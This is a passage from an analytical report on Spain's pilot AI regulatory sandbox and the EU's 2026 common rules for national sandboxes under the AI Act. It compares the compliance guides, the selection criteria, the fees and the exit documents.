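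AESIA (2025) describes the guides as the result of the "work, learning and experience" of the sandbox. It is hard to tell how much of their content came from the companies, because the decree kept the drafts confidential until the State Secretariat chose to publish them. Comparing the preliminary and final versions would give the best evidence of what the organisers learned from the pilot.

The set has three parts, as the OECD's entry on it, *Spanish AI regulatory sandbox pilot guidelines for the European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026), explains. Guides 1 and 2 introduce the act's concepts and risk levels, with examples. Guides 3 to 15 are technical and cover:

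- conformity assessment, quality management and risk management;
- human oversight, data governance and transparency;
- accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity;
- logging and technical documentation;
- monitoring after sale and the handling of serious incidents.

Guide 16 is a manual for a set of checklists, one for each obligation. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) summarises its method as assessing the degree of compliance, identifying gaps and planning how to close them. For example, a small company that sells CV-screening software might work through the logging checklist and find that its product records the final ranking but not the version of the model that produced it. The company would note the gap, add the missing record to its plan and make someone responsible for the work. It would then do the same for human oversight, data governance and the other obligations. The method resembles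 the self-assessment in the pilot, except that no official examines the result.

The guides are not binding, so a company that follows them has no guarantee that a regulator, particularly one in another country, will accept its work. AESIA's *Manual de checklist de guias de requisitos* (2025) describes them as practical recommendations for the period before harmonised European standards are ready. They may still matter in practice in Spain, since AESIA publishes them and will also supervise the act. AESIA planned to revise them once the EU had approved the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the act in July 2026. *Spain Issues Guidance Under the EU AI Act*, on the law blog Inside Privacy, notes that the guides are also available in English. This makes them more useful to authorities and companies elsewhere.

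When the ministry announced the participants in April 2025, it predicted that the guides would influence European rules and standards. The decree allowed Spain to pass the results to the Commission and required the State Secretariat to set up channels with standards bodies. These provisions made influence possible, but they do not show that the pilot led to a change in any EU rule.

### What the results can show

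The lessons officials have stated publicly are very general. At the closing event, González Veracruz concluded that it is "possible to innovate while we regulate" (in the Spanish Government's English translation) and that regulation can make companies more competitive. The ministry also reported praise from the AI Office's representative. In its announcements, the ministry does not specify which requirements companies found hardest, what they changed in their systems or how many hours the work took, and it quotes no participants.

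The decree required the State Secretariat to publish a report with its conclusions, good practices and recommendations from the pilot. The closing release mentions the guides but no such report. The ministry may consider the guides sufficient, since it described them as containing the conclusions. But the guides are advice for companies, and a report could also have covered what went wrong, which advice did not work and why one system failed to finish.

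Some of the basic figures are inconsistent. In April 2025 the ministry expected up to 18 small and medium-sized companies and six start-ups at the first meeting. In June 2026 it gave the same numbers for the companies behind the 44 applications. The selection resolution lists 40 different applicants, so the later figures are at best incomplete. The press coverage does not resolve this. El Derecho's *España concluye con éxito el primer 'sandbox' de inteligencia artificial de Europa* (2026), a news agency report, closely follows the ministry's release and repeats the figures.

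The pilot provides reasonable evidence that well-prepared companies can work through the high-risk requirements with close support. Eleven of the 12 companies finished in about 14 months, in sectors as different as recruitment and electricity. The pilot also shows that several Spanish regulators could take part in one project, which is useful because Article 57 gives national authorities a similar task.

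The pilot is much weaker evidence about what the act will cost an ordinary company. The participants volunteered, were selected partly for their mature products and good documentation, and received free advice that most companies will not get. The budget of 4.3 million euros was roughly 390,000 euros for each system that finished, although it presumably also paid for the guides. An authority could not offer that level of help to everyone. The pilot had no comparison group of companies that used only the guides, so it cannot show how much the personal advice added.

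Completing the pilot did not establish that a system was legally compliant or safe. The State Secretariat selected the companies, advised them and then judged whether its own advice had worked. It could ask for specific tests, but the ministry has not reported whether any were requested.

The pilot also lacked some of the most sensitive uses. Officials rejected all the applicants from education, migration and justice, and the resolution lists none from law enforcement. AI systems in these areas can affect whether someone gets a university place or asylum, and public authorities often use them on people who cannot refuse. Experience with a sleep platform or a freelance marketplace may not transfer well to these systems.

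The decree also reserved no place in the pilot for consumer groups or people the systems would affect. The consumer federation CECU (2023) had submitted comments on the draft decree, and the expert advisers could come from associations, but companies and officials did most of the work. This probably made the guides better at explaining how to comply than at identifying harms that providers overlooked.

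Another objection is that the pilot gave participants a competitive advantage. The decree denies this on the grounds that everyone would benefit from the published guides. That argument is only partly convincing, because participants had about eight months of training and advice before the guides appeared and, unlike their competitors, could ask regulators about their own products.

Justo Hidalgo (2026), head of AI at the industry association Adigital, argues in *Qué es un 'sandbox', la infraestructura que Europa necesita* that Europe needs sandboxes as permanent infrastructure, with a common design that turns supervision into learning for institutions. He stresses that they improve the support companies receive without relaxing the rules. The Spanish pilot fits his description of company support well. It fits his description of institutional learning less well, because other authorities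 can learn from Spain's guides but have little information about the experience behind them.

### The Spanish AI bill

The decree cannot be the basis for a permanent sandbox because it was to lapse after 36 months, in November 2026, or earlier if the AI Act became applicable in Spain. The pilot closed before then, so it also cannot fulfil Spain's duty under Article 57 to keep a sandbox in operation.

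On 26 May 2026, the Spanish government approved an AI bill that would allow more sandboxes. Only market surveillance authorities and notifying authorities could create them. Notifying authorities approve and monitor the outside bodies that assess products. Each sandbox would have to stay within its authority's sector. For example, the aviation safety agency could perhaps run one for aircraft systems, but not for recruitment software.

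The bill would also require every sandbox to include the authorities that set policy in the sectors it covers and the relevant authorities for fundamental rights. In the pilot, the State Secretariat could choose whether to invite other authorities as observers. The change would bring in expertise on discrimination and privacy from the start, but having more participants could slow each project.

The ministry presents these provisions as a continuation of the pilot. At the closing event, AESIA announced that it would open new calls for sandboxes under the bill, but the ministry's account gives no dates. The Spanish parliament still had to pass the bill before the new rules could take effect.

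## The Commission's common rules for national sandboxes, 2025 to 2026

Article 58 of the AI Act left the practical conditions for sandboxes to the Commission. The Commission published a draft in December 2025 and adopted the final text, Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/2487, on 10 November 2026. It applies to every AI regulatory sandbox under the act. The regulation was the most likely place for Spain's experience of selecting and supervising companies to shape binding EU rules on sandboxes.

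The regulation begins with 26 recitals, numbered paragraphs that explain the reasons for the rules. Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026), an entry in a Norwegian database of EU law, reproduces them. The draft, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), set out the procedure in ten articles. The adopted recitals confirm the draft's general design and show where the Commission changed it. They do not cover every step, so details below that come only from the draft, such as most of the time limits, may differ in the adopted articles.

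### A later deadline and a sandbox for the AI Office

The draft required member states to have a sandbox by 2 August 2026, in line with the act at the time. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the act before that deadline. The EU published it on 24 July 2026. The recitals of the implementing regulation give the new deadline as 2 August 2027.

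Without the extra year, states would have had to open their sandboxes three months before the common rules existed. Under the draft, the rules would take effect 20 days after publication. If the Commission kept that delay, the rules took effect on 1 December 2026, leaving states eight months to adapt their plans.

Other provisions of the omnibus, which extend real-world testing and access to sandboxes, applied from 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*.

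The omnibus also allowed the AI Office to open a Union-level sandbox for the systems listed in Article 75(1) of the act. In the act's original version, these were systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a chatbot from the company that trained its underlying model. The AI Office supervises such systems, so a national authority would be poorly placed to advise on them. When the omnibus was still a proposal, the law firm CMS expected the sandbox to operate from 2028. The final recitals state only that the AI Office may establish one, in close cooperation with the national authorities.

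The Commission's draft of the common rules covered national, regional and local sandboxes and the one that the European Data Protection Supervisor may run for EU institutions. The final regulation also covers the AI Office's sandbox, which must give priority to small and medium-sized companies and to "small mid-caps", firms that have just outgrown that category.

### Who can take part

Suppose a Portuguese start-up is developing software that ranks candidates for university places, which is a high-risk use. Under the draft, it would fill in a form about itself and its project. The authority would then check that the applicant was a public or private provider, or the representative of a provider from outside the Union. It would also check that the system was not yet on the market or in service, unless the provider was about to modify it substantially. The start-up could apply together with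 a university that planned to use the software.

These conditions are broad. They do not require the system to be high-risk, and the final recitals open sandboxes to any provider within the scope of the AI Act. Most of the filtering therefore happens at the selection stage, for which the draft listed five criteria:

- the applicant's need for a sandbox, because of a specific regulatory or practical difficulty;
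- how much regulators and the sector could learn from the project;
- its contribution to the public interest and EU policy;
- the maturity and economic viability of the proposal;
- how innovative the system is.

The final recitals explain these criteria in more detail and soften one of them. A draft recital referred to the "maturity and competitiveness" of the system, which could have favoured companies that were already successful. The final version refers instead to the maturity of the proposal, which authorities may weigh against their own capacity and the other criteria. It also counts a new way of complying with the law or protecting fundamental rights as innovation, so the start-up could argue that its technique for detecting discrimination is new even if its ranking method is ordinary.

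Authorities may add their own criteria if these are reasonable and proportionate. They may also focus on several strategic sectors for a period, provided the sandbox still provides national coverage.

The draft gave rejected applicants a right of appeal under national law. Under the final recitals, an appeal should include the applicant's right to be heard and to see its file, and the authority's duty to give reasons for its decision.

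### Fees and subsidies

Small and medium-sized companies take part free of charge unless a project causes exceptional costs, as the act already provided. The final recitals extend the same terms to public authorities, which helps hospitals and local councils that develop their own systems.

Larger companies may have to pay a fee. The draft allowed a fee proportionate to the costs and required authorities to publish a price list while applications were open. Under the final recitals, the fee may equal the actual costs of the services, and the authority must tell the company about it before participation starts. The draft also required every provider without an office or branch in the Union to pay a participation fee, whatever its size. The final recitals include no such charge and call for non-discriminatory costs, which suggests that the Commission dropped it.

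A new recital covers the EU's state aid rules, which restrict public subsidies to companies. Free expert advice for selected companies might look like a subsidy. The Commission says that guidance and supervision in a sandbox are typically not economic activities, to the extent that the authority is exercising public powers. It links this position to admitting companies fairly, limiting participation and sharing the results widely. Spain had defended its pilot similarly in its decree, arguing that competitors would benefit from the published guides. The argument is stronger under the EU rules because they also require results from later projects to be published, although a company can still keep its own exit report private.

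### The sandbox plan and the power to stop a project

Once a provider is selected, it agrees on a sandbox plan with the authority. The draft required the plan to cover the timetable and end date, the objectives, the legal requirements under examination, any use of personal data and the safeguards against risk. If the start-up wanted to try its software on real applications at a university, the plan would have to include that test too.

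The plan also affects what becomes public later. Under the draft, the provider had to do its best to identify confidential information in the plan, and authorities could presume they were free to disclose the rest. A small company without a lawyer might easily overlook this.

The authority or the participant could propose changes or an extension, but both had to agree, and they had to settle an extension at least 30 days before the planned end. The authority could suspend a project because of a serious risk that nobody could reduce, a breach of the plan, or a reasoned request from the participant. Only the first of these grounds is in the act itself. The draft treated a breach of the plan as a case in which "no mitigation is possible". This is a loose reading of the act's wording, since a company can often correct a missed deadline or an incomplete log.

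The AI Act leaves some products, including vehicles and aircraft, mostly to their own safety laws. The Commission's final recitals allow real-world sandbox tests of high-risk AI in these products only to the extent that those laws have incorporated the Act's requirements. The draft was less restrictive and also directed member states to provide access to public infrastructure where such tests needed it.

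### What the exit documents are worth

Under the draft, the written proof was evidence for the company to show to others. It had to list the activities the company had completed and the legal requirements the authority had examined, and state whether the project had finished. The exit report was mainly for learning. It added the main regulatory questions, how the participants resolved them, any serious incidents, and practices that others could copy. The authority had to deliver it within two months of the project's end.

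The start-up's written proof might record that the authority had examined the company's training data and arrangements for human oversight. The exit report might explain how much a university employee needs to know about the ranking to overrule it. Other companies with similar software would probably find the exit report more useful.

Neither document certifies the system. The draft stated that they lack the legal effect of a declaration of conformity, and the recitals of both versions state that leaving a sandbox is not an approval to sell. The final recitals add a reminder to market surveillance authorities and notified bodies to take the documents positively into account. This repeats Article 57(7) of the act, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, so the documents' legal weight did not change.

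One draft rule might discourage some companies from applying. If a market surveillance authority later investigated the system, the sandbox authority had to supply information beyond the two documents on request. Information a company revealed while asking for advice could therefore reach the officials who enforce the law. This helps protect the public, but a company with a serious problem may prefer to ask a private lawyer.

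The main changes between the two versions are these:

| Issue | Draft, December 2025 | Final recitals, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for national sandboxes | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Fees for larger companies | Proportionate to costs, with a published list | Up to the actual costs, without discrimination |
| Public bodies | No special terms | Same terms as small companies |
| AI Board templates | Authorities take them into account | Authorities apply them, with narrow exceptions |
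| Other authorities | Data protection authority, if the project uses personal data | Also authorities for other laws at issue, including fundamental rights |
| Exit documents | Evidence, but no presumption of conformity | The same, with a reminder of the act's duty to take them into account |

### Personal data

The Commission consulted the public and the European Data Protection Supervisor before it finished the rules. The public consultation was originally due to close on 30 December 2025, but the Commission's notice inviting comments, *Regulatory Sandboxes*, gives a closing date of 13 January 2026. The supervisor delivered formal comments on 6 March (EDPS, 2026). It had already issued joint opinions on the original AI Act proposal and the omnibus with the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities. In the draft, the Commission expected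 to consult the board as well, but the final regulation cites only the supervisor.

The final recitals go further than the draft on the role of other regulators. Under them, data protection authorities should supervise any use of personal data in a sandbox. If a project raises questions under other laws, the authorities responsible for those laws, including bodies that protect fundamental rights, should join as appropriate. The recitals do not attribute this change to the supervisor's comments, and Article 57 already included a similar duty. The change could equally have come from the public consultation or from a wish to match the act more closely.

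Their presence helps companies, because the act protects a company from fines under another law only if the authority for that law takes part. If the data protection authority does not take part, the act does not protect the start-up from fines over how it handles applicants' records.

Admission to a sandbox does not in itself allow anyone to reuse personal data. The conditions of Article 59 still apply, and an implementing regulation cannot loosen them. The start-up, for example, would have to show that its software improves a public service or find another legal basis, such as the applicants' consent. Companies whose products clearly fall outside Article 59 may therefore get a good deal of advice from a sandbox but no easier access to data.

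### Whether companies will look for a lenient authority

Marcelin reports criticism that providers may choose the less stringent sandboxes, and that authorities have uneven resources and little time. The omnibus eased the time pressure. The common rules could make the choice of sandbox matter more, because they open sandboxes to any provider under the act and are meant to lead to mutual recognition of results. If the Portuguese start-up expected an easier time in another country, it could apply there and bring the documents home.

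The Commission mainly seeks to make national sandboxes uniform. Under the final recitals, authorities should apply the AI Board's templates and may adjust them for a particular project only where this is "strictly necessary and duly justified", whereas the draft required them only to take the templates into account. Authorities must also use common selection criteria, and published exit reports should appear in at least one official EU language, preferably one that many foreign providers understand. A regulator in Germany could then read what a Spanish or Estonian regulator had accepted.

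These rules make procedures similar but do much less to make supervision equally strict. Two authorities can use the same template while one asks for independent tests and the other accepts the company's word. An authority that receives a weak exit report can still find that the system breaks the law, since the report creates no presumption of conformity. The lack of a presumption is probably the best safeguard against lenient sandboxes, but it also means that honest participants gain less from demanding ones.

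Over time, evaluation could reveal the differences. The draft required authorities to publish their annual reports and to take the AI Board's template into account when writing them. Under the final recitals, the AI Board and the Commission should jointly evaluate the sandboxes' effects and management. An independent body may, but need not, carry out the evaluation.

Joint sandboxes could help with uneven resources among member states. Small states can share experts under a simple agreement such as a memorandum of understanding. The Commission also encourages authorities to use existing test facilities and innovation hubs, but it announces no new funding for this in the recitals.

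On 4 December 2026, the member states also agreed a Council Recommendation on sandboxes in general, which the Commission had proposed in September. *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (Divissenko, 2026) describes it as non-binding. According to *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (The Brussels Times, 2026), it sets minimum elements for a shared European framework, states that sandboxes can include temporary exemptions from legal requirements, and recommends that governments keep administrative burdens low.

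### The rules compared with Spanish practice

The common rules resemble the Spanish pilot in outline, but they differ on several points that matter to applicants:

| Issue | Spanish pilot | Common EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | Based in Spain, or in a consortium with a representative there | Any provider within the scope of the AI Act |
| Systems | High-risk systems in the 2025 selection, nearly ready for use | Draft: any AI system not yet in use, or due for substantial modification |
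| Selection | Innovation, impact, explainability, maturity and technical report | Draft: regulatory need, learning, public benefit, maturity and innovation |
| Sectors | The two best applications in each | Authorities may favour several strategic sectors |
| Cost | Free advice for all | Free for small companies and public bodies, possible fees for others |
| Other regulators | Invited at the organisers' discretion | Data protection authorities supervise any use of personal data, and others join as appropriate |
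| Objections | Dismissed without reasons in the final decision | Right to be heard, to see the file and to receive reasons |
| Final documents | No effect on the company's self-assessment of compliance | Other authorities take them into account |
| Lessons | General guides | Exit reports on each project, published with consent |

In selecting participants, Spain favoured mature, well-documented systems, while the Commission's criteria give more weight to companies with an unresolved legal problem. Spain rejected nine applicants because they had not shown that their systems were high-risk. Under the EU rules, real uncertainty about how to classify a product might count in an applicant's favour, since the final recitals mention unclear legal requirements as a reason for admission.

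In the pilot, Spain's selection decision did not explain why the Airbus assistant counted as high-risk. Under the draft, an exit report would also have to record that question and how it was resolved, if the project had examined it. Airbus could still have refused to have the report published, although the draft allowed authorities to publish key findings that were not confidential.

These differences do not rule out Spanish influence. The Commission could have learned from the pilot's weaknesses as well as its strengths, and the AI Office had been in contact with the organisers since the first meeting in April 2025. For example, the duty to give reasons for a rejection would have corrected a fault in the Spanish selection. But that duty is also a common principle of administrative law, so the Commission would not have needed the pilot as a source for it.

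The timing suggests that the pilot could have had some influence on the Commission's rules, more on the final version than on the draft. The Commission published the draft while the Spanish companies were still taking part, nine days before the ministry announced the 16 guides. It could have drawn on earlier contacts with the organisers, but not on the pilot's completed results. By November 2026, the pilot had been over for five months. But the largest changes between the draft and the final version probably have other sources. The new deadline and the AI Office's sandbox came from the omnibus, and the stricter use of templates addresses the concern about fragmentation that the Commission had already expressed in the draft.

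Germany, like Spain, had practical experience. In March, the digital ministry of the German state of Hesse reported on a pilot it had run with Germany's Federal Network Agency and federal data protection commissioner to test the conditions for setting up AI sandboxes (Ministerium für Digitalisierung und Innovation des Landes Hessen, 2026). The report includes a section on the Commission's draft. A feature that the EU rules share with Spanish practice could therefore have come from Germany, from older sandboxes in finance or from the AI Act itself.

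The draft and final recitals both encourage pilot projects before a state has formally designated its authorities. Spain had done roughly this, though neither version names it.
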